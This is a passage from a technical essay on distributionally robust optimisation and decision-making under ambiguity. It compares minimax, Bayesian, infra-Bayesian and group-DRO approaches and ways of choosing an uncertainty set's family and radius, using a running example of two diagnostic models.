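Kuester and Wieland consider the increase in loss moderate, partly because a large percentage rise in a small loss can mean little in practice. The implied beliefs are harder to accept, because a bank with no reason to favour any of the four models would have acted as if it were almost certain of one. That model had the highest loss even under the rule designed for it, so it dominated the worst case partly because of losses that no rule of this kind could have avoided.

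The minimax rule was also fragile. A small increase in its weight on the previous interest rate sharply raised the loss in one of the other models, in which people base their expectations mainly on the past. The Bayesian rule left a wider margin for such errors. Later data did not support the beliefs that the minimax rule implied. Kuester and Wieland gave the models equal probabilities at the start of 1999 and updated them each quarter. By the end of 2005, the model that had determined the minimax rule had a probability of about 10%, while another had reached 70%. The bank could have used these figures to revise the Bayesian rule, but not the minimax rule, which takes no probabilities as input.

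The test covers four models of one economy, and with a different collection the minimax rule might have balanced several of them. Still, the test shows why Sims wanted decision-makers to look at the implied prior. The bank could not have learned from the minimax rule's moderate loss that it was relying almost entirely on one model.

### Worlds too large to describe

Sims's procedure assumes that the decision-maker could form a useful prior given enough time. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, starts from cases where this is impossible. The standard guarantees for Bayesian learning require that the true world, or something close to it, is among the agent's hypotheses. An agent that is part of the world generally cannot meet this condition, because a complete description of the world would have to include the agent and everything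 more complicated than it.

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a convex set of distributions, which describes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. Suppose an agent observes an endless series of digits in which every second digit is 0 and the others follow a pattern too complex for it to represent. The agent can still hold the hypothesis "every second digit is 0", which is the set of all distributions with that property. It has no probabilities for the other digits, so it cannot calculate a single expected utility for a plan. It can calculate the lowest expected utility that the hypothesis allows, and if the hypothesis is true, the plan's actual expected utility is at least that high. Kosoy's argument for the maxmin rule is based on this guarantee, not on a preference for known odds.

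Infra-Bayesian agents avoid plan reversals by counting what they would have gained in situations that did not occur. In the urn example, after hearing "not yellow", the agent keeps the original probabilities of red and black and adds the chance that it would have won on yellow. If yellow pays, a bet on red is worth $(30 + 60 - b)/90$, which may be as low as 1/3, and a bet on black is worth $(b + 60 - b)/90 = 2/3$, so the agent stays with black. If yellow pays nothing, it bets on red. The agent carries out both plans without enlarging the set, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that its choice depends on a prize it can no longer win. A defender can answer that, by the agent's original standard, following the best plan from the start will do better than reconsidering at every step.

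The usefulness of the guarantee depends on the hypothesis. If the set includes a world in which every plan ends equally badly, all plans have the same worst case and the maxmin rule cannot rank them. The agent also needs at least one true hypothesis, although a true partial description of the world is easier to find than a complete one.

### What each side would have a designer do

Suppose the hospitals' records suggest that condition 5 makes up 20% of cases, but are too sparse to rule out any share from 10% to 50%. A designer who follows Sims would calculate the minimax choice, B, and then the belief that would justify it, that the share is at least 30%. If that belief seems plausible, the designer can use B. If it doesn't, they would write down what they do believe and choose the model with the lowest expected loss, which is A if the average of their estimates is below 30%. Sims would also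 have them check that the uncertainty set covers the most important doubts, not just the ones that are easy to model.

Under Al-Najjar and Weinstein's approach, a designer whose best estimate is 20% would also choose A, but worst-case reasoning is still justified in some situations. They explain Ellsberg's choices as a habit from ordinary life, where the person who offers a bet may have arranged the odds. Caution is rational against such an opponent but a mistake with an urn that nobody has manipulated. By this reasoning, a designer should train against the worst case when attackers look for a model's weak points, but not when the mix of patients changes for reasons unrelated to the model.

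Gilboa and colleagues would first ask whether the evidence justifies the figure of 20%. If it does, the designer should use it. If it doesn't, the designer can reasonably keep the model already in use or choose B for its better worst case, but should acknowledge that either choice has a drawback. A designer persuaded by Kosoy would define the set using only what they trust about the hospitals, and choose a complete policy in advance, including how the system should respond to what it learns.

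Kuester and Wieland recommend a mixture for people who have some confidence in their probabilities. The designer weights the expected loss under the best estimate by $1-e$ and the worst expected loss over the set by $e$. A's score is $3(1-e) + 6e = 3 + 3e$, so the designer picks B when $e$ is above 1/3. At $e = 1/3$, the implied probability of condition 5 is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 20\% + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 50\% = 30\%$, which the designer can still compare with the records. New records can change both the estimate and the range.

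## Choosing which shifts the set contains

So far, the choice between models A and B has depended on one number, the share of cases that come from condition 5. A developer who sets a limit on that share has already assumed that the mix of hospitals may change while the scanners, the diseases and the doctors' labelling habits stay the same. An equally cautious developer might expect new scanners and need a different set. Neither can tell from the training data who is right, because the data predate the change, so each developer's set reflects a judgement about which dangers matter.

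Most sets belong to one of four families:

| Family | What the adversary may change | What the set leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting sets (KL and chi-square balls, caps) | How common each observed case is | Cases that never occur in the data |
| Wasserstein balls | The cases themselves, at a cost that grows with distance | Large changes to many cases |
| Group sets | The shares of named groups | Changes within a group, and groups nobody named |
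| Causal and task-specific sets | Whatever experts expect to vary | Whatever they expect to stay fixed |

Reweighting sets therefore exclude the sixth hospital from the earlier example, whatever their radius. A Wasserstein ball can include that hospital's images if they are close to existing ones by the developer's measure of distance. But developers often rule out changes to the labels, and the ball then contains no distribution in which the same image indicates a different disease.

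### Reweighting single cases

Reweighting sets are attractive because nobody has to name the groups at risk. If a group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data, the distribution containing only that group has a chi-square distance of $1/\alpha - 1$ from the nominal one. A ball of radius 4 therefore contains the distribution of every group that makes up at least 20% of the data. In 2018, Hashimoto and colleagues used sets based on f-divergences to pursue fairness without demographic information.

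The trouble is that the cases a classifier gets wrong are also a group. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that this can defeat the purpose of the set. Suppose that the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and let $e$ be the share of cases the model gets wrong. All wrong cases have the same loss, so the adversary has no reason to prefer one to another and makes them all more common by the same factor. The worst-case error rate then depends only on $e$. For a chi-square ball it is

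$$e + \sqrt{\rho\,e(1-e)},$$

until it reaches 100%. It rises with $e$, so ranking models by their worst case gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary accuracy.

Suppose the losses of A and B are error rates in percent, and A gets 3% of all scans wrong and B 4%. At $\rho = 0.25$, A's worst-case error rate is 11.5% and B's is 13.8%, so the developer picks A. When the adversary could change only the shares of the five conditions, A's worst expected loss at the same radius was 5, and the developer picked B. Changing the family of the set therefore reverses the choice.

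Developers cannot easily train on error counts, so they use a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues show that with such a loss, if the model can represent any function and the developer knows the training distribution exactly, at least one solution of the robust problem makes the same predictions as the most accurate ordinary classifier. They also show that with finite data and two classes, every point where robust training can settle is also a point where ordinary training can settle with a steeper loss, one that penalises large mistakes more heavily. The robust and ordinary classifiers can still differ because the losses differ, but the steeper loss mostly makes training more sensitive to outliers such as mislabelled cases. In regression, where developers usually train and test with the same loss, the robust solution can give real protection, though with the same sensitivity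 to outliers.

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues let the adversary reweight only whole groups that the developer specifies. Groups might be classes, subtypes such as influenza A and B, or the times and places of data collection. They tested this with linear models on eight datasets. On all eight, reweighting single cases led to more errors on unshifted test data than ordinary training did. On a census dataset used to predict income, reweighting the classes cut the error rate under the worst class mix from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error rate from 15.3% to 18.7%. On satellite images, the ordinary error rate rose from 25.2% to 32.2% and the worst-case rate did not improve. These tests used the same groups and radius as the training, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a developer picks the wrong groups.

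### Protecting the worst-off group

Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, lets the adversary choose any mixture of the named groups. The worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group, so the developer solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_g}[\ell(\theta, z)],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of cases in group $g$. With the five conditions as groups, this selects B.

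The size of a group has no effect on the result. If condition 5 made up only 1% of cases, A's mean loss would be 1.1 and B's would still be 4, and group DRO would still select B. A developer confident that the share would stay at 1% could not defend this choice as a precaution against a shift, and would have to argue that patients in condition 5 have a claim to a decent model even at everyone else's expense. This argument resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off members of society. But Rawls was concerned with people's prospects in life, and a group with a high error rate may be well off in other ways.

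Group DRO also shares some awkward features of maximin. A model with a loss of 11 in every condition ties with A, although A is far better for four fifths of patients. If one group's scans are so blurred that every model does badly on them, that group determines the result even when little can be done for it, much as one economic model dominated the central bank's minimax rule. The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups. If the developer sorts the hospitals into two regions, with conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5 in one and condition 4 in the other, A's worst group loss is 3.5 and the developer picks A.

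Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, compared methods on five datasets on topics such as income, credit card default and online shopping. They evaluated the methods on groups formed by combining a yes-or-no attribute with the outcome. Those groups were unavailable in training to all the methods in this table, so the two that use group DRO first estimated groups by clustering similar cases. TabPFN is a model pretrained on many synthetic tables.

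| Method | Mean group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 72.1% | 44.7% |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 72.9% | 46.0% |
| GEORGE (group DRO) | 72.7% | 62.9% |
| TabPFN | 73.8% | 47.9% |
| TabPFN adapted with group DRO | 79.3% | 72.6% |

The protection appears to involve no loss of accuracy in this table, but the table's mean gives each group equal weight, however rare it is, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the average user loses. Suppose a model is right for 95% of a majority that makes up 90% of users, and for 30% of the rest. It is right for 88.5% of all users, but its mean over the two groups is 62.5%.

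Accuracy on the worst group improves greatly, and the training objective seems to be responsible. When Kim and colleagues adapted the same parts of TabPFN with the average loss and then with group DRO, group DRO gave worst-group accuracy 21 to 25 percentage points higher in each of five comparisons. There were exceptions to the overall pattern. On census data from Massachusetts, where the original TabPFN already reached 77.0% on its worst group, the adapted version reached only 70.9%. On taxi journeys, GEORGE did worse than the ordinary network on both measures.

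### Robust to one set, fragile to another

Two uncertainty sets can reweight the same cases and still protect against different risks. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) compares families of sets by their *worst-case sensitivity*, the rate at which the worst expected loss rises as a set begins to grow from a single distribution. Apart from constant factors, this sensitivity has a simple formula for each family. The table applies these formulas to the two models from the chi-square example, which have the same mean loss, but one has a rare disaster (losses of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 17) and the other a rare success (11, 11, 11, 11 and 1).

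| Small set | Sensitivity | Rare disaster | Rare success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square ball | Standard deviation | 4 | 4 |
| Total variation ball | Highest loss minus lowest | 10 | 10 |
| Cap on how common a case may become | Mean minus lowest loss | 2 | 8 |
| Floor on how rare a case may become | Highest loss minus mean | 8 | 2 |

A strict cap penalizes unusually good results, even though the resulting CVaR depends only on the worst cases. Each case can become only slightly more common, so the adversary has to take probability from the best cases and spread it over all the others. With a cap of 1.25, the model with the rare disaster scores 9.5 and the one with the rare success scores 11, so the developer picks the first. With a cap of 5, which gives the CVaR at $\tau = 0.2$, the ranking reverses.

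Gotoh and colleagues show the same conflict in a version of the newsvendor problem. A shop buys units for 2 and sells them for 10, and each unit of unmet demand costs it 4. Demand is usually low but occasionally very high. Ordering 24 units gives the highest expected profit. Under a chi-square ball the shop orders 44, which reduces the very large losses on days of high demand. Under a cap of 1.45 it orders 18, which lowers its best profits and makes the large losses worse. By the chi-square measure, ordering 18 is therefore less robust than ordering 24. Ordering 44 instead of 24 cuts expected profit from 13.2 to 3.3 but lowers the standard deviation only from 211 to 186.

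A 1-Wasserstein ball gives the shop no protection over a wide range of radii. Its penalty depends on the steepest rate at which the shop's result changes with demand. Each lost sale costs 10 when demand is below the order, and each missing unit costs 4 when demand is above it. The steepest rate is 10 whether the shop orders 24 units or 44, so the penalty doesn't affect how much it orders.

Families do not always conflict like this. Gotoh and colleagues also chose portfolios from 30 industry stock indices to limit the CVaR of losses. Portfolios built with a total variation ball or with a cap were less sensitive on both measures, although each type did best on its own measure.

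### Evidence from real shifts

Tests on real shifts have been less encouraging than tests in which researchers know what will change. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) compared 19 methods on 15 prediction tasks, such as whether a diabetic patient would return to hospital within 30 days. They trained models on some domains, such as certain regions or types of school, and tested them on others. Tuned boosted trees lost about 1 to 34 percentage points of accuracy in the new domain.

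The methods included DRO with chi-square and CVaR sets, and group DRO with domains as the groups. None consistently beat boosted trees. The comparison puts DRO at a slight disadvantage because Gardner and colleagues applied it to simple neural networks, but robust training did not help those networks much either. The robust methods tended to narrow the performance gap between familiar and new domains by doing worse in the familiar ones, without doing better in the new ones, so a developer who looked only at the gap would wrongly conclude that they had helped.

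Two features of the test put DRO at a disadvantage. Gardner and colleagues tuned every method for accuracy in the familiar domains, which doesn't favor settings that protect against new ones. Also, a group set built from the training domains contains only mixtures of those domains, and the new domain may be unlike any such mixture.

In *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested 60,000 configurations of models and training methods on five tabular datasets. The most common shifts were in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. For example, two people with the same recorded age, job and income may differ in whether they have public health insurance because of unrecorded differences between the states they live in. A reweighting set can contain such a change, because reweighting can make insured people more common among those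 with a given job and income. But the set also contains many other changes, and the adversary uses the most damaging one, which may have little to do with the difference between the states.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested 22 methods, five of them forms of DRO, on 7,650 shifts from one US state to another. They also converted each person's record into text, turned the text into numbers with a language model, and trained a small network on the result. Among the shifts where the best method led by more than one percentage point, the small network performed best in 85% when predicting income, 78% when predicting whether people had moved house, and 45% when predicting public insurance. The DRO methods can therefore have performed best in at most 15%, 22% and 55% of these shifts, respectively.

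Fine-tuning the network on 32 labelled cases from the new state improved the insurance predictions by an average of 1.2 points, and by 5.4 points in the 500 hardest moves. A developer who can get even a few cases from the new environment may do better to use them than to guard against many imagined shifts.

### Using knowledge of the task

Sometimes people in the organisation know what is about to change. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large US online retailer whose model predicted which new customers would stop buying. The training data covered customers who joined between January and September 2012, when discounts never exceeded 20%. In October 2012 the retailer launched its first "buy one, get two free" offer. Before the offer, customers who received large discounts by email were more likely to leave, but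 afterwards they were more likely to stay. The model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random customer who leaves above a random customer who stays, fell from 0.729 to 0.676.

Researchers built this model in September 2013, when the offer was already eleven months old. The offer was missing from the data only because it takes a year to learn whether a customer has stopped buying. A developer who had asked the marketing department could have expanded the uncertainty set to include a change in the effect of discounts.

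A *causal* set formalises this kind of knowledge by fixing the relationships that the developer decides come from a stable mechanism and letting the others vary. In the hospital example, a tumour causes a shadow on a scan, which should hold everywhere. A printed mark in the corner may also go with tumours, but only because one hospital sends its sickest patients to the machine that prints it. A causal set would keep the first relationship fixed and let the second weaken or reverse, so a model that relied on the mark would perform poorly in the worst case. If the experts are wrong about the mechanism, the set does not protect against that mistake.

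Kim and colleagues' experiments give some evidence that matching the set to the shift helps. They compared the group set with a second set, which allowed the inputs to move slightly and the relationship between inputs and outcome to vary among the patterns found in different parts of the training data. On the five datasets where groups changed in size, the group set gave better worst-group accuracy (72.6% against 69.3%). When they trained on one state's census data and tested on another's, the second set did better (71.9% against 68.3%). TabPFN without either set reached 64.2%.

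Knowing the direction of a shift can matter as much as knowing its kind. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, prove a bound on the extra loss in a new environment. One term grows with the distance between the new distribution and the nearest member of the set, and another grows with the set's radius. A ball extends in every direction, so the developer sacrifices some performance to protect against shifts in all of them, although the shift will take only one.

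Li and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated shop that sells two products, where shortages of the second cost more. Their set contained normal distributions whose average demand could move by a limited amount in any direction, and most of the extra stock in the robust order was for the second product. DRO could beat ordinary training when demand rose mainly for that product. When demand rose mainly for the first, DRO did about as well as ordinary training with a small set, and increasingly badly as the set became much too large. Restricting the set to normal distributions was also a useful assumption, because with an unrestricted 1-Wasserstein ball the robust order would have been the same as the ordinary one.

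### What the set holds fixed

Sims warned in 2001 that researchers tend to put the wrong things in their uncertainty sets. The economists he criticised took the worst case over the coefficients of a simple model of the economy, which was easy and uncontroversial. They settled larger open questions by assumption, such as whether steady inflation raises or lowers output in the long run, and how likely a central bank was to lose control of prices once interest rates reached zero. Their models ignored the possibility of zero rates, but the Federal Reserve cut its main rate almost to zero in December 2008.

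Sims also showed that a set of this kind can have almost no effect on the decision. Suppose a policymaker chooses $x$ to bring its effect, $ax$, close to a target $y$. The strength $a$ is uncertain, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25. The choice that minimises the expected squared error is $x = 0.8y$, so for a target of 10.5 the policymaker should choose 8.4. Ignoring the uncertainty would lead to a choice of 10.5. The economists' models instead treated $a$ as uncertain only for departures from a normal state. If the normal target is 10, the choice becomes $10 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 10.4$, which is almost the same as if the policymaker had ignored the uncertainty.

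Sims attributes the habit to economists' reluctance to assign probabilities to publicly disputed questions, on which they tend to assert their own views instead. The word "robust" then makes this worse by suggesting that someone has dealt with the uncertainty. The same could happen in machine learning when a developer trains against small pixel changes, which are easy to define, and assumes that the hospital's patients and equipment will never change.

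Leaving a danger out of the uncertainty set may make a worst-case design riskier than one that accepts some failures inside the set. Chen, Aravena and Zhou argue this in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* for controllers, the devices that keep machines such as aircraft stable. They compare two controllers for a simple system with two uncertain parameters, $p$ and $q$, which follow normal distributions. The uncertainty set is a square that has a 91% probability of containing the true values. One controller keeps the system stable everywhere in the square, while the other fails in a corner covering about 0.02% of it.

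The first controller fails whenever $p$ exceeds 10, just beyond the square's edge at 7, even though it looks safer. The second works at much higher values of $p$ as long as $q$ is high too. Over all possible values, the first has a 2.3% probability of failure, 112 times that of the second. In another example, the square covers 99% of the probability, and the worst-case controller is 22,000 times as likely to fail.

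These ratios depend on the controllers that Chen and colleagues picked, and a worst-case controller with more margin on $p$ would have done better. They also depend on knowing the distributions, and people who use worst-case sets often don't know them. Still, the examples show that a worst-case design isn't always safer.

The same can happen with A and B. Suppose a new scanner will produce 3% of scans, and A has a loss of 10 on them and B a loss of 60. Even if condition 5 makes up 40% of the remaining scans, A's expected loss is $0.97 \times 5 + 0.03 \times 10 = 5.15$, and B's is $0.97 \times 4 + 0.03 \times 60 = 5.68$. A developer who picked B because of its guarantee for the five conditions would have the higher expected loss.

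Robey (2025), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, develops a compromise between optimising for the average domain and optimising for the worst one, for models that will be used in many domains. The developer minimises a quantile of the loss across domains, for example the loss that the model does not exceed in 90% of them. Robey proves that as the quantile approaches 100%, the method recovers a predictor that relies on causal relationships. However, like value-at-risk, a quantile does not reflect the size of the losses beyond it, so a developer still has to check that failures in the remaining domains would be tolerable.

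### Checking the choice

A developer can detect many badly chosen sets by looking at the worst distribution. Robust training already produces weights or altered cases, and a doctor can look through the fifty scans with the highest weights. If most of them have wrong labels, the set is making the training focus on errors in the data. If the weights imply that nearly all future patients will be over ninety, the developer should follow Sims's advice and discard the result.

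Comparing the robust model with the ordinary one also helps. If they make the same decisions at every reasonable radius, as in the shop with the Wasserstein ball, the set has no effect. If they differ, the developer should score both under several families. Gotoh and colleagues suggest looking first at the ordinary model's losses. A long tail of large losses is a reason to choose a set that penalises that tail, such as a chi-square ball or a floor on the weights, over a mild cap.

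Past shifts provide a harder test. A developer with ten years of scans can train on the first seven and test on the last three, or leave out one hospital at a time. The robust model should have a lower loss than the ordinary one on the held-out data, since a smaller gap between training and held-out losses proves little. If its loss isn't lower, the developer can check whether the patients changed or whether the same scans were diagnosed differently, and choose a family that includes that change. Duan and colleagues also recommend simulating plausible shifts and reporting both average and worst results.

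None of these tests covers dangers that have never occurred and that nobody has thought to simulate. For those, the developer has to ask the people who buy the scanners, admit the patients and write the labelling rules what they expect to change. The developer then needs a rough probability for each expected change outside the set, and a rough loss under each model. In the example with the new scanner, A and B tie when it produces about 2% of scans, so the developer would need to know only whether the hospitals plan to buy enough of the scanners to exceed that share.

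## Choosing the size of the set

After deciding which shifts the set contains, a developer must decide how large those shifts may be. Researchers have proposed procedures that derive this limit, the radius, from a confidence level or an acceptable loss, which are more familiar than a distance between distributions. Each procedure still requires the developer to choose at least one number or criterion, and that choice expresses an attitude to risk. Two conventional settings can lead to opposite choices between models A and B from the same 100 records.

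### Covering the true distribution

Developers commonly make the set just large enough to contain the true distribution with a chosen high probability, usually 90, 95 or 99%. If the true distribution is in the set, the model's true expected loss cannot exceed its worst expected loss over the set. That worst expected loss is therefore an upper limit on the true expected loss with at least the chosen probability.

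For sets based on reweighting, statistical theory gives a way to choose the radius. Ma, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint*, describe the rule when the true and nominal distributions belong to the same family and differ only in $d$ unknown parameters. With $n$ observations, $n$ times the chi-square distance between them approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. In the running example, the only relevant unknown is the share of condition 5, so $d = 1$. A variable with this distribution is below about 3.84 with probability 95%, so the radius for 95% confidence is about $3.84/n$.

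Suppose that condition 5 makes up 20% of the records however many the developer collects. A and B tie at a radius of 0.0625, which leads to these choices:

| Observations | Radius | Greatest share of condition 5 | A's worst expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.192 | 37.5% | 4.753 | B |
| 61 | 0.0630 | 30.04% | 4.004 | B |
| 62 | 0.0620 | 29.96% | 3.996 | A |
| 1,000 | 0.0038 | 22.5% | 3.248 | A |

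The developer picks B with up to 61 observations and A with 62 or more, although nobody's dislike of the loss of 11 has changed. The 62nd observation only makes the estimate of condition 5's share slightly more precise.

The choice of confidence level encodes the developer's risk attitude. At 90%, the developer switches to A after 43 observations, and at 99% after 106. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) object in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* that people choose these levels without looking at the data or the objective, and that there is no reason to expect levels chosen this way to perform well.

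Technical details matter as much as the confidence level. With a KL ball at 95%, the switch comes after 68 observations. If the developer treats the shares of all five conditions as unknown, $d$ is 4, the radius grows to about $9.49/n$, and the switch comes after 151 observations. But only condition 5 affects the choice, and its share does harm only when it is unexpectedly high. A developer who wants 95% confidence only against a high share can use the smaller 90% set, because half of that set's errors are in the harmless direction.

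Wasserstein sets need far more data. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, gives the standard radius for a set that misses the true distribution with probability at most $\beta$. For large samples it is

$$\rho_n = \left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max(m,2)},$$

where $m$ is the number of input variables and the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on how heavy the distribution's tails are. With two variables, halving the radius takes four times as much data. With ten it takes 1,024 times as much, and an image has thousands.

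### Telling two distributions apart

Hansen and Sargent, the economists who developed multiplier preferences, use a related test. Suppose a statistician guesses whether the developer's records came from the nominal distribution or the worst-case one by picking whichever makes the records more likely. The *detection-error probability* is the chance that the guess is wrong, averaged over the two possibilities. The developer makes the set as large as possible while keeping this probability above a limit, often 10 or 20%, which excludes distributions that the data could easily have ruled out.

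The probability of guessing wrongly between shares of 20% and 30% is about 20% with 50 records, 12% with 100 and 5% with 200. If a developer with 100 records limits this probability to 10%, the set must extend slightly past 30%, and the developer picks B. With a limit of 20%, the set stops short of 30% and the developer picks A. The 95% coverage rule also leads to A with 100 records. All three settings are conventional, and the developer cannot use the records to choose between them.

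### What more data cannot settle

Under both procedures, the set shrinks towards the nominal distribution as records accumulate. This makes sense if the developer is only worried that the estimate is wrong, but they may have other reasons for caution.

The share of condition 5 may change after the records end. If the developer thinks a planned hospital merger could add five percentage points to it, more past records will not reduce that figure. Adding those five points to the 95% limit moves the switch from 61 observations to 245.

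Another is a dislike of rare, severe losses even when their probability is known. A radius that shrinks with the data expresses only uncertainty about the estimate, so this attitude needs a term of its own that stays fixed. For instance, the developer can take the worst CVaR over the set instead of the worst expected loss. With a 95% chi-square set, A's score is then

$$1 + \frac{10}{\tau}\left(0.2 + 0.4\sqrt{\frac{3.84}{n}}\right),$$

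as long as the share in brackets is no greater than $\tau$. At $\tau = 1$ this gives the switch at 61 observations. At $\tau = 0.8$ the developer keeps B until there are about 384. At $\tau = 0.5$, A's score never falls below 5, and the developer picks B however much data there is. The value of $\tau$ can't come from the records, so the developer has to get it elsewhere, for example by asking the people affected.

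The attitude to ambiguity can have its own setting too. *On the Tradeoff Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* proposes sets with a shape, which represents the ambiguity, and a size, which represents how optimistic the decision-maker is. If the shape is the 95% chi-square set and the developer moves every distribution in it halfway towards the nominal one, the switch to A comes after 15 observations. The resulting set is identical to an ordinary set with 67% confidence, so choosing a confidence level also means choosing how optimistic to be. This set still shrinks to a point as data accumulate, so the size parameter does not replace a fixed term for known risk.

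### Tolerating a chance of failure

A manager may find it easier to limit how often a system fails than to choose a radius. Ma and colleagues convert between the two for investors, treating a radius and a failure limit as equivalent if the best achievable result is the same under both. In their example, a radius of 0.01 corresponds to allowing at most a 2% probability that the portfolio's return falls below −13%.

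The tolerated probability of failure and the definition of failure then express the risk attitude. If a failure is a loss above 10, A fails in 20% of cases and B never does, so a developer who tolerates 5% picks B and one who tolerates 25% picks A. Like value-at-risk, this limit ignores how far losses exceed the threshold. The translation also calculates the chance of failure under the nominal distribution, so it describes an attitude to known risk and gives no protection if that distribution is wrong. Ma and colleagues propose the translation partly because the coverage rule has a similar weakness, in that a confidence level may mean nothing if the true distribution is outside the assumed family.

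Bertsimas and Sim's *budget of uncertainty* uses a failure probability to set the size of a different kind of set. Suppose a constraint contains $N$ uncertain quantities, each of which can vary by a known amount around its normal value. Soyster's original method from 1973 protects against all of them taking their worst values at once. Bertsimas and Sim protect against any $\Gamma$ of them doing so. If the quantities vary independently and symmetrically, Bertsimas and colleagues report that the constraint fails with probability at most

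$$e^{-\Gamma^2/(2N)}.$$

Suppose a hospital reserves computing time to analyse 100 scans overnight, one after another. Each scan normally takes 10 minutes but can take anything from 8 to 12, so the normal total is 1,000 minutes. The hospital must reserve $2\Gamma$ minutes more to protect against $\Gamma$ slow scans:

| Tolerated chance of running out of time | Budget $\Gamma$ | Extra minutes | Increase |
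|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 1% | 31 | 62 | 6.2% |
| 0.1% | 38 | 76 | 7.6% |
| None | 100 | 200 | 20.0% |

The extra time is an example of the *price of robustness*, the performance that a decision-maker gives up for protection. Reducing the limit from 5% to 0.1% adds only 26 minutes, while removing the last 0.1% adds another 124. The percentage increase also shrinks as the number of scans grows, because independent variations tend to cancel out. With 10,000 scans, a 1% limit requires a budget of 304 and adds only 0.6% to the time. With nine scans or fewer, the formula gives a budget larger than the number of scans, so the hospital would have to protect against all of them.

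The small reserve of 62 minutes depends on the assumptions about scan times. Suppose each scan takes either 8 or 12 minutes with equal probability, but the hospital knows only the means, variances and correlations of the times. In that case, the guarantee in the survey by Bertsimas and colleagues is a failure probability of at most $1/(1+\Delta^2)$, where $\Delta$ is the margin in standard deviations. A 1% limit then requires almost ten standard deviations, or 199 extra minutes, which is nearly enough to cover every scan taking 12 minutes. And if a slow network delays all the scans together, their times are not independent, and a 62-minute reserve will run out much more often than 1% of the time.

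### Held-out performance and the frontier

Machine-learning developers usually choose settings by *cross-validation*. They train a model on part of the data with several radii, score each version on the rest, repeat this for different splits and keep the radius with the best average score. The choice of score encodes the attitude to risk. On data with the usual mix of conditions, A has a lower mean loss than B (3 compared with 4), but B has a lower CVaR at any $\tau$ below 2/3.

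Choosing the size by mean score often leads to little or no robustness, as Gotoh and colleagues found in two applications. Their robust problems used a penalty instead of a radius. The number $\delta$, the inverse of the $\lambda$ in multiplier preferences, set the amount of robustness, with $\delta = 0$ giving ordinary optimisation.

For a model that diagnoses breast cancer from 569 cases, $\delta = 0.2$ gave the best average score, only 1.1% better than ordinary training, but reduced the variance by 33%. At $\delta = 0.4$, the average score was about the same as with ordinary training, and the variance was almost 40% lower. The second application was a portfolio of ten industry indices, based on only 50 months of returns. Every positive $\delta$ reduced expected utility, so a developer who looked only at the mean would have chosen $\delta = 0$. But at $\delta = 3$, the variance of utility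 was 42% lower than at $\delta = 0$, and expected utility was only 0.07% lower.

Gotoh and colleagues prove that this pattern is general when the objective is smooth and strictly concave. With a KL penalty and plenty of data, a small $\delta$ changes results on new data by about

$$\text{fall in mean} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}k\,\delta^2, \qquad \text{fall in variance} \approx 2k\,\delta,$$

where $k$ depends on the problem. At $\delta = 0.1$, each unit of mean performance given up therefore reduces the variance by about 40 units. The ordinary solution is at the top of the curve for mean performance, where the curve is flat, so a small step away costs almost nothing. The variance is generally still sloping at that point, and the same step lowers it noticeably. With limited data, robustness can even raise the mean slightly, as in the cancer example, but this effect disappears as the sample grows.

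Models A and B don't allow such a favorable trade-off. A developer who can only mix them, using B for a fraction of the scans, loses mean performance in proportion to that fraction, because the ordinary solution, pure A, is at the end of the range rather than at a flat peak.

Gotoh and colleagues recommend drawing a *frontier*, a curve of mean against variance for different values of $\delta$. The developer can estimate it with the bootstrap:

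1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original one, with replacement.
2. Solve the robust problem on the new dataset for each value of $\delta$.
3. Calculate the mean and variance of each solution's results on the original data.
4. Repeat this many times, average the means and variances, and add to each average variance the variation in the mean between repetitions.

As $\delta$ increased along the portfolio's frontier, the variance fell quickly up to a $\delta$ of about 5 and more slowly after that, while the loss in expected utility grew. Gotoh and colleagues considered values between 2 and 5 reasonable. Sets with 90, 95 and 99% confidence corresponded to values of 55, 58 and 63, which are extremely conservative. In three later 50-month periods, the portfolios from these sets again had low variance but substantially lower expected utility.

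The developer expresses a risk attitude by picking a point on the curve. Gotoh and colleagues note that some people may prefer values above 10. Variance penalises unusually good results as well as bad ones, as does a small chi-square ball. The proof covers only small $\delta$, though in the experiments the benefits diminished as $\delta$ grew.

### Fixing the acceptable loss

*Robust satisficing* reverses the usual procedure. The developer names an acceptable expected loss and chooses the model that meets this target over the largest set. If the target is $T$, model A meets it up to a chi-square radius of

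$$\rho = \left(\frac{T-3}{4}\right)^2$$

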